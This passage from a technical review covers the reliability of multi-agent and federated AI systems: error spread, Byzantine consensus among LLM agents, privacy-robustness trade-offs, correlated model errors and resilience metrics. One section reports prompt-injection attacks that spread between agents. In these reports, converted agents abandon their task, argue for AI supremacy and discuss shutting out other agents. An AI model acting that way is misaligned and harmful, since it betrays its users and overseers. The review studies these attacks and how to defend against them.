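A link between two agents can carry a correction as easily as a mistake. *From Spark to Fire* offers a simple model of the mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, plant one false claim in a group and count the agents that go on to repeat it or rely on it. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, and each agent that holds it convinces a given reader with probability β. The probability in the next round is

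(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…],

where s₁, s₂ and so on belong to the agents whose messages agent i reads. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads three others that all hold the false claim, it has a 1 − 0.63³ = 75% chance of adopting the claim in a single round.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to experiments with four layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
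| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh, with no centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The values of δ are very small, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. A single message was less convincing in the mesh, but the claim still reached nearly every agent.

According to the model, a rare error grows at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the links feed back on one another. If seven agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 6 and, with the mesh's values, βρ is 2.22, about 90 times δ. Removing links would not help much, because even two agents that read each other's messages give a ρ of 1. Raising δ is more promising, for instance by making agents check claims against an outside source. The criterion does not capture all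 spread, because an error can travel from one end of a strictly one-way chain to the other even though ρ is zero.

Xie and colleagues' defence is a program that sits between the agents, records which message each claim came from, and intervenes when a suspect claim starts to spread. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

This ranking of the layouts differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who found chains the most fragile, but the two studies measure different things. In a chain, the last agent builds directly on the work it receives, so one bad hand-over can spoil the final product even if few agents ever held the false belief.

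### A hostile agent at the hub

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a game called the Stag Hunt to test what happens when an agent lies about its intentions. Four agents each announce one word, then secretly choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. A hare is always worth 3 points, and an agent that hunts the stag without everyone's help gets nothing. The hostile agent always announces "stag" and always hunts the hare. In a star layout, the hub sees every announcement and the outer agents see only the hub's.

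| Layout | Hostile agent | How often the other agents chose the stag |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every message | None | 82% to 89% |
| Everyone sees every message | One | 50% |
| Star | None | 24% |
| Star | One, in an outer position | 28% |
| Star | One, at the hub | 13% |

In a star layout, cooperation was roughly half as high with a hostile agent at the hub as with one in an outer position. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the star layout and the hostile agent multiply each other's effects, but the figures support this only for a hostile hub. Most of the fall in cooperation came from the star layout itself, and a hostile agent in an outer position made no clear difference.

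The agents responded to what they were told about the layout as well as to the messages. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, cooperation in the star layout was 88%. El Mir and colleagues suspect that telling agents about players they can't see makes them worry about those players' intentions. However, the prompt that didn't mention the hiding also left out the number of players, and cooperation rose to 100% even where every agent could see everything, so the change in wording probably explains part of the effect.

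The honest agents sometimes earned more when they cooperated less. One agent hunted hares in every round, so the group could never catch the stag, and the best response was to hunt hares too. The honest agents earned 2.6 points a round with a hostile hub but only 1.5 when everyone saw every message, because in the second case they chose the stag half the time. Agents running Qwen and Llama kept trying for the stag and earned 0.45 points a round, while those running Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares permanently after the first betrayal and earned 2.42.

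### Can one good agent outweigh six bad ones?

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report success with six of seven agents faulty (85.7%). Classical agreement without signatures tolerates only two of seven.

The CP-WBFT method weights agents by confidence. Each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one agent with a score of 0.95 outweighs six with 0.80. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

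The score can be the confidence the agent states, or it can come from a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. With the classifier, the group chose correctly on every question in every layout. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of arithmetic questions but only 20% to 40% of questions about responding safely to users.

The choice of faulty agents explains much of this success. They were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and they did not try to deceive anyone. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models usually got them right and weak ones often didn't. Even so, 70% of the agents' first answers were correct in the arithmetic test where agents stated their confidence and the group was fully connected. If the honest agent was always right,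 the six "Byzantine" agents were right about 65% of the time. A simple majority vote would have answered many of those questions correctly.

The result does not contradict the one-third limit, which covers nodes that may do anything. These faulty agents followed the protocol, sent all their neighbours the same answer and did not deliberately misstate their confidence. A capable agent could also work out the answers to the questions alone, whereas the three controllers in the classical proof could learn A's order only from messages.

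No way of counting or weighting reports can work when six of the seven agents are actually hostile, because all six can give the same wrong answer with the same confidence an honest agent would have in the right one. A user who cannot check the answer sees six confident agents disagreeing with one. Verde's referee can identify a single honest provider only because it repeats the disputed calculation.

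### Letting the receiver set the confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that a hostile agent can claim a confidence of 1.0. The objection is weaker against the classifier, but the classifier needs access to every model's activations. A company that runs all the agents has that access. In an open network, a stranger's node would have to report its own activations and could falsify them too.

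In Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent uses its own model to rate its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 and ignores anything the neighbours claim about themselves. It then applies the W-MSR filter for numbers to these ratings, discarding up to F of the lowest-rated answers, but only ones it rates below its own. Finally, it revises its answer in the light of the rest. If F is 1 and an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, it discards the answer rated 0.2 and considers the other two.

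The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after six rounds of discussion in fully connected groups of seven. The hostile agents gave wrong answers and, under CP-WBFT, claimed full confidence.

| Questions | Strong model | Hostile agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
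| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One lying agent severely damaged CP-WBFT's results, while SAC prevented most of the damage. But in all four tests, the strong agents would have done slightly better answering alone. Discussion did help them in some other tests. With a different layout, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the MATH questions rose from 77% to 80%, and in one test with small open models, the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68% to 72%. Weaker agents often gained more. Seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds of discussion, compared with seven calls if each answers once.

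If no agent has more than F faulty neighbours and the network is (F + 1)-robust, SAC guarantees that a reliable agent keeps only answers it rates at least as high as the lowest rating it gives to any reliable agent's answer. The W-MSR filter needs a (2F + 1)-robust network, but it makes a stronger guarantee, that the honest nodes converge. The usefulness of SAC's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the ratings. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low ratings and stay wrong.

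The attack was also simple, because the hostile agents replayed a weaker model's answers and did not try to persuade the agents rating them. A receiver has to read a message to rate it, so a well-written message might persuade the receiver to rate it highly.

### Instructions that travel between agents

Prompt injection is text that tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions. In a group of agents, the instructions may also lead the agent to pass them on. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes two early demonstrations from 2024. In Prompt Infection, a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. In Agent Smith, a similar attack spread through images and the agents' memories.

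Attacks spread more easily between agents that trust each other. An agent may distrust a web page but accept a request from another agent in the same company. If that other agent has read the page, its request may be the attacker's. A signature doesn't help, because the message does come from the trusted agent. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) describes a security specialist's demonstration of attacks that spread this way, in which every component appeared to be working normally.

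*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) documents this spread in an experiment with six agents given a shared programming project. One agent had instructions to promote an idea and could only send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its memory file openly argued for the idea at the end.

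The harmless ideas spread among most of the models tested. The AI-supremacy idea spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some converted agents abandoned the programming task. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but agents often discussed converting or shutting out those that had not joined. That would be a danger in any network whose members can vote to expel a node.

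Layout also affected how many agents adopted an idea. Few did when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on. In another test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files. Some ideas lasted ten meetings in a row, though many became vaguer along the way. If agents pass an idea on with probability p at each meeting, it tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. When p is one in six, each agent must meet more than six others.

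OpenAI found a related problem using GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for weaknesses in its models. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that planted instructions led agents in simulations to carry out a harmful task and copy the instructions into their own emails or files. OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting one another, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

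The easiest defence with a measured result is a warning in each agent's standing instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short note there about self-spreading ideas made the agents almost immune. The warning is worth adding, although an attacker who knows about it may find wording that gets past it. Training also helps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red's attacks, had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. That test measures a single model's resistance, not how far an instruction would spread through a group.

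Neither defence is certain to stop every message, so the network also has to limit what a deceived agent can do. Antipov recommends treating other agents' messages as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that once agents share memory, rolling back the group is much harder than rolling back one agent. If an operator restarts a deceived agent but leaves the planted text in a shared file, the agent will read it again.

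## Where the requirements conflict

Improving one property of a network often weakens another. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training through failures by letting its copies of the model differ. Warnings about hostile agents made honest agents less likely to agree, and registries that admit everyone also admit false raters. Privacy causes a more direct conflict, because most defences against hostile nodes depend on inspecting what each node sends.

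### Privacy hides what a robust rule compares

The updates that clients send in federated learning can reveal their training data. Sen and Dasgupta describe attacks that reconstruct training images and text from gradients alone. Clients that distrust the server therefore want to hide their updates, but the server needs to compare those updates to apply the median or Krum.

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C hold the updates 2, 3 and 4. A and B share 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70. A sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72, B sends 3 − 50 + 70 = 23, and C sends 4 − 20 − 70 = −86. None of these numbers reveals an update, but they add up to 9, the correct total.

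A server that receives only the total of its clients' values can compute their average but not their median. If nine clients report 10 and one reports 1,000, the server receives 1,090, the same total as if all ten had reported 109.

Secure aggregation also does nothing to stop the finished model from revealing the data behind it. Differential privacy addresses this by adding calibrated random noise. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs S,

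P(output in S with one data set) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S with the other) + δ.

If δ is negligible, adding or changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. An ε of 10 is therefore a very weak guarantee.

In training, each client first shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, which caps how much one record or client can change the result. If the clients trust the server, the server can add the noise once, after combining the updates. Otherwise, each client adds its own noise before sending its update.

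When clients add noise to their updates, hostile updates become harder to detect. Suppose the honest updates have a length of at most 1, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million parameters. The noise in one update then has a length of about 10 (0.01 × √1,000,000). A hostile update of length 10, all of it in one harmful direction, is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another.

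### The cost of privacy and robustness together

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the least error that any method must accept if it resists f hostile nodes and also hides each record from the server. With n nodes, m records per node and d parameters, the error is at least roughly

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²,

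ignoring constants and logarithms. G measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ, as in the earlier bound for robustness alone.

Privacy alone adds d/(ε²nm²) to the error. This term grows with the number of parameters, because each one needs noise, and shrinks with the number of nodes, because their noise partly cancels out. It quadruples when ε is halved and falls to a quarter when each node's data doubles. Robustness alone adds (f/n)G². If G stays the same, weakening privacy or adding data per node does not reduce this term. The middle term is the additional error from requiring both privacy and robustness.

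The middle term is f/d times the first term, which represents privacy alone, so with three hostile nodes and a million parameters the middle term is negligible. This holds only with a well-chosen aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the known guarantees multiply the middle term by d, making it f times the first. With three hostile nodes, the two privacy terms together would then be four times as large as the first term alone.

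The rule that Allouah and colleagues propose examines every possible group of n − f updates. It measures each group's spread in the direction where the group varies most, then averages the group with the smallest spread. With ten nodes, three of them hostile, there are 120 groups, but with thirty nodes, nine of them hostile, there are 14 million. Researchers have since developed a faster variant.

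Hiding single records may not be enough. A specialist hospital's records resemble one another, so noise that hides one patient may still reveal that the hospital took part. User-level privacy protects everything a client holds. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, derived a bound for this case, assuming that the clients trust the server but not one another or outsiders. The squared distance between the trained model and the best one is at least roughly

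(f/n) × G²/μ² + (1 + f/n) × dG² log(1/δ) / (μ²ε²(n − f)²),

where μ again measures how sharply the loss curves. The part before the plus sign is the cost of robustness alone. In the factor 1 + f/n, the 1 stands for privacy alone and the f/n for the extra cost of having both. Because fewer than half the clients can be hostile, this extra cost is at most half the cost of privacy. Hostile clients also leave fewer honest ones to hide among. With ten clients, going from no hostile clients to two raises the privacy part from 1/10² to 1.2/8², which nearly doubles it.

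The number of records per client does not appear in this bound because, in the worst case, a client holds m copies of one record, and further copies add no information. Only more clients, a smaller model or weaker privacy will help. For a million parameters, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the privacy part falls below G²/μ² only above about 3,400 honest clients, again ignoring constants. A phone keyboard has far more clients than that, but a group of ten hospitals has far fewer.

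Xiang and colleagues also give a method that matches the bound, up to constants, for bowl-shaped losses. Before applying a robust rule, the server blends each client's message with the combined update it published in the previous round. That update is already public, so it reveals nothing new. The client's own contribution becomes a smaller share of the blend and therefore needs less noise.

Many guarantees in this field assume that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, which is false even for simple quadratic losses. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) proved convergence without that assumption, for clients that don't trust the server. They tested their method only on small models that classify handwritten digits.

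### What noise does to a trimmed mean

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulated 20 institutions training a classifier on synthetic data. About 30% of the cases belonged to a rarer class, which stood in for fraud or illness. In the runs under attack, five institutions reversed and doubled their updates. The server's trimmed mean dropped the six highest and six lowest values of each parameter. The F1 scores are for the rarer class.

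| Method | Attack | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average | Yes | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Plain average with privacy noise | Yes | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise | Yes | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Adding noise to the trimmed mean cut F1 from 0.393 to 0.119. It also left accuracy below the roughly 70% that a model could reach by always predicting the most common class. Nayak explains that noise disturbs the order of the values, which the trimmed mean uses to find the extremes.

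This noise provided very little privacy. Nayak's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9.3, but it assumes that each client takes part in only one round in twenty. In the algorithm, every client takes part in every round, which raises ε to about 186 by the same formula. Without an attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy stayed close to that of the plain average, but Nayak gives no F1 score for that case, so trimming itself may account for some of the drop from 0.722 to 0.393. The result illustrates the conflict but is weak evidence of how large it would be in a real network.

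Adding more noise can reduce the generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that this gap first widens and then narrows as clients add more noise.

In the attack used in their proof, the hostile nodes first watch the honest updates to work out whether a particular record is in the training data, then choose harmful updates that depend on the answer. With little noise they can often tell, and a little more noise makes their harmful updates harder to detect. With a lot of noise they can no longer tell, and the model depends less on any single record. Experiments with seven nodes, one of them hostile, showed the same rise and fall on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and a broadly similar pattern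 on small photographs.

A small gap between performance on training data and on new data does not mean a model is good, since a model that learned nothing would do equally badly on both. Boudou and colleagues also note that practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where more noise widens the gap.

### Comparing updates without reading them

Cryptography can partly resolve this conflict. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar (2025) let the server learn the distances between updates but not the updates themselves. Their scheme uses secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them.

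Suppose A's update is the single number 5. A picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives client number x the piece 5 + 3x. B's update is 9 and its multiplier is 1, so client x receives 9 + x from B. A single piece does not reveal the update it came from. Each client subtracts one piece from the other, squares the difference and sends the result to the server. Clients 1, 2 and 3 send 4, 0 and 4. Only one quadratic curve passes through these three points, and its value at x = 0 is 16, the squared distance between 5 and 9. In the full scheme, the clients also add shared random values that vanish at x = 0, so the server learns nothing else from the curve.

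The server uses these distances to choose each update's nearest neighbours for mixing and then to apply Krum. The clients help it retrieve only the final result. The scheme needs n to be greater than both 3f and 2(z + f), where z is the number of clients that might pool what they see to spy on others. With ten clients, it can therefore tolerate three hostile clients and one spy, or two of each. The server must not collude with any client.

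Each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, to roughly 100 times the size of the model for ten clients and a million times for a thousand. The method therefore suits a group of hospitals better than a network of phones, and hospitals have the most to gain from it, since noise does the most harm in small groups. But the server can still tell from the distances which hospital is unusual, and the finished model may leak data.

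### Honest nodes that look hostile

Even when the server can see every update, it may exclude honest nodes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each honest node in 1% of rounds, independently. An honest node then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 rounds without a flag. If one flag leads to a ban, a network that starts with 100 honest nodes has about 37 left after 100 rounds and almost certainly none after 1,000.

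A flag is also weak evidence that a node is hostile when attackers are rare. If ten of 1,000 nodes are hostile, a detector that catches 90% of hostile nodes in a round flags nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about ten honest nodes.

Requiring three flags within ten consecutive rounds before a ban cuts the chance of wrongly banning an honest node over 100 rounds from 63% to at most about 1%. SENTINEL's count of violations works on the same principle.

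However, this calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and for a node with rare data they are not. The same unusual patients, dialect or camera angle will trigger the detector repeatedly. A clinic flagged in half of all rounds has about a 95% chance of being banned within the first ten. Requiring repeated flags before a ban therefore protects ordinary nodes from chance false alarms but does little for unusual ones.

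### Which hospitals lose influence

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured this effect in 54,214 training runs on three medical data sets, each split by the hospital or region that supplied the data. The table shows results for the coordinate-wise median when every node is honest. An influence of 1 means that a node has an equal share of influence. The scores use a different measure for each data set, so they are comparable only within a row.

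| Data | Node with the least influence | Its share of the data | Its influence | Score with plain average | Score with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Switzerland | 6% | 0.49 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Breast cancer, 6 regions | US South | 18% | 0.64 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions, 6 centres | Centre 0 | 53% | 0.48 | 49.6 | 44.3 |

The median gave less weight to nodes whose updates were furthest from the rest. In the heart data, the furthest node was the smallest hospital, with 30 patients in the training set, but in the skin data it was the centre with more than half the images. Krum, which keeps only one update, scored 23.2 on the skin data.

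Weighting each hospital in proportion to its data, which seems fairer, gave centre 0 53% of the weight, so the weighted median returned its update. The other five centres had almost no influence on the model and gained almost nothing from taking part. When centre 0 was hostile, it controlled the result. Malkani recommends choosing which updates to keep by counting nodes, and only then weighting the ones that remain.

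Malkani also repeated each run without the attacker, to separate the harm done by the attack from the harm of losing that node's honest data. When centre 0 attacked, the loss of its honest data lowered the score under the unweighted median by 7.5 points, while the attack itself lowered it by only 3.8. A wrongly excluded hospital can lose even more, since in some runs a hospital's accuracy on its own patients was as much as 42 points lower when it stayed out of the network.

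A gentler remedy limits unusual updates without removing them. Centred clipping measures each update's distance from a reference point and shortens that distance if it exceeds a limit. With no attackers, it scored within 0.2 points of the plain average on the skin and breast cancer data and 2.5 points above it on the heart data. When the largest hospital attacked, the attack itself lowered the score by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data.

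On the breast cancer data, though, centred clipping lost 8.7 points when the largest region attacked, while the median lost only 3.6. A rule that still counts input from unusual nodes also counts input from hostile ones. The tests used simple linear models and only four to six nodes, so larger networks may behave differently. A group that small can also phone a hospital before banning it.

### Copies that fail together

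Work is easier to check when nodes are uniform. ByteDance can find a defective GPU by comparing hashes because its healthy machines produce identical results, and Verde's referee relies on the same property. But identical nodes also have the same bugs and miss the same problems.

Suppose three nodes vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single node.

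Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases when ρ is 0, in 3.7% when ρ is 0.3 and in 10% when ρ is 1.

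Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. A Google model and a Writer model did so 99.87% of the time, with no publicly known link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be more independent.

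Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would lead even otherwise unrelated models to agree. This agreement affects a vote in the same way whatever its cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

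Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

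Kohli chose many items on which human annotators disagree, so some of these shared "errors" are defensible answers. On another task, the panel was right 88.7% of the time and the gap was smaller, at 7.6 points, but the best single judge still beat the panel.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations. No method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8%. These figures rest on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by all 67 models.

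### How much diversity helps

Buying models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a designer would do better to test specific pairs than to count families.

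*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a system may be less diverse than its number of providers suggests. One reason is that developers often use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distilled models can inherit the larger model's exploitable weaknesses, so an attack that works on one model may also work on related models.

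Separate designs do help with software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of one program and ran them on a million random inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131, a reduction of two-thirds. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

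The experiment repeated a famous one by Knight and Leveson. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the independently written programs in that earlier study also failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A clearer specification may therefore help as much as another version.

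A network can also use uniformity and diversity for different jobs. Two identical machines can run each calculation and compare hashes of the results, which catches defective chips. Separately designed pairs can then vote on the answer, which gives some protection against shared bugs. A vote of three needs at least six machines and three designs that must each be maintained.

### Protection on small devices

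Few edge devices have that much capacity to spare, and even a single protection can strain them. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) measured the burden of masking updates on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a bank card. With 50 clients and updates of 8,192 numbers, each client computed for 432 milliseconds per round and uploaded 787 kilobytes, about 12 times as much data as without masking.

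Half a second is unimportant if the clients train once every few hours, but the extra traffic can be a serious problem. At 1 megabit per second, the upload takes about 6 seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to the size of the update, an update of a million numbers would take about 13 minutes. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) found that protection against clients or servers that break the protocol adds more work, because the participants must also exchange signatures, acknowledgments and consistency checks.

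Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) found that the delay grew more than proportionally with the number of bits per value. For LeNet-5, a small image classifier, accuracy had almost levelled off at four or five bits, so higher precision would have added delay for very little gain in accuracy. Using the smallest model and the lowest precision that are adequate for the task therefore makes the delay much shorter.

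Secure enclaves add far less delay. *Private Computation Space* (2026) compared a federated learning server inside an enclave with an ordinary one, using Raspberry Pi clients on farms. In one application, a training round took 14.49 seconds with the enclave and 14.40 without it. In another, it took 146 seconds either way. The clients' training took up most of each round, so faster clients would make any delay at the server more noticeable.

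An enclave could also ease the conflict between privacy and inspection, because it can take the median of individual updates without showing them to the server's owner. The clients would then depend on the enclave's hardware. After the cheap physical attacks of 2025 and 2026, relying on it is reasonable only if the server is in a building the clients trust.

Designers can also free up resources for protection by shrinking the model. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) describes heart monitoring on a Raspberry Pi 4. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 made the model 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast and cut energy use by 17% to 44%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the saved time and energy could be used for encryption.

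Sen and Dasgupta recommend tiered protection, with light safeguards on the sensors and heavier ones on a gateway, a more powerful machine that serves many sensors. This suits sensors that run on batteries, but an attacker who captures the gateway may be able to alter the readings of every sensor behind it. Even a sensor without the resources for stronger measures can sign its readings, which would let a server beyond the gateway detect any changes the gateway makes.

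## How the requirements are specified and tested

An operator that has to trade privacy or speed for protection needs to state how much protection it wants. The requirement has to specify an attack and a level of service, because otherwise no test could show that a network falls short. "The network must be robust" specifies neither. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "robustness of what", the performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbances it has to withstand. A requirement for a network of many nodes needs a little more detail than these two elements.

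### What a checkable claim states

The table sets out a claim for a hypothetical mobile network with 100 cells, each the area that one base station serves. An AI controller runs the network using small programs from outside companies.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and kind of faulty nodes | Up to five cells send false reports and coordinate with one another, or one outside program is hostile |
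| What the attacker knows | The AI models, the attack detector and its thresholds |
| How far honest nodes differ | An honest cell may carry up to ten times the median traffic, as near a stadium |
| Which parts are trusted | The controller's hardware, its operating software and its cryptographic keys |
| What loss is tolerated, and for how long | Service stays above 90% of normal for as long as the attack lasts |

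Leaving out any line of the specification can make the resilience claim meaningless. A network that tolerates five crashed cells may still fail if five cells send false data. A detector tuned on quiet suburbs may wrongly flag a stadium's cell on match days, and differences between honest nodes also affect the breakdown point. The line about trusted parts is easy to forget, but a median gives no protection if the attacker controls the machine that computes it.

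Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge at three levels, which Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) define in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. A black-box attacker can only use the model and see its outputs, a grey-box attacker knows part of the model, and a white-box attacker knows all of it. White-box tests show how bad the damage could get. Keeping the model secret is weak protection, because a black-box attacker can train an imitation of it, design an attack on the imitation and use that attack on the original.

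### Measuring one outage

Suppose a hostile program starts altering the data that the controller uses. Service is the share of normal traffic that the network delivers on time.

| Minutes since the attack began | Service | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 70% | Nobody notices |
| 4 to 10 | 40% | An alarm sounds at minute 6 and staff investigate |
| 10 to 20 | 80% | The network runs on fixed rules instead of AI |
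| After 20 | 95% | A clean copy of the AI takes over, but a few cells are still off |

A graph of service over time is called a resilience curve, and Farooq and Zhu define several measures on it. The depth of the loss is 60 percentage points. Detection took 6 minutes and recovery another 14. The area lost adds up the missing share of service over time:

L = sum of (1 − Qₜ/Q_max),

where Qₜ is the service at time t and Q_max is normal service. Here it is 4 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the attack did as much harm as a complete outage of 6.8 minutes. If the alarm had sounded at minute 1 and the later steps had taken just as long, the area would have been 3.8.

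Two of these definitions can make an operator's performance look better than it was. Farooq and Zhu count recovery time from the moment of detection, so an operator that took an hour to notice the attack could still report a recovery time of 14 minutes. Their sum for L also stops when service settles at its new level. They measure the remaining 5% shortfall separately, as the residual deficit. If the last few cells stay off for a day, that deficit equals the loss of 72 minutes of full service, over ten times the loss before service settled.

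Availability depends on the level of service that counts as working. If service has to be at least 90% of normal, the network was down for 20 minutes, and its availability for a 30-day month was 99.954%. If 75% is enough, it was down for 10 minutes, and its availability was 99.977%. The "five nines" (99.999%) that telecom companies often quote would allow only 26 seconds of downtime a month.

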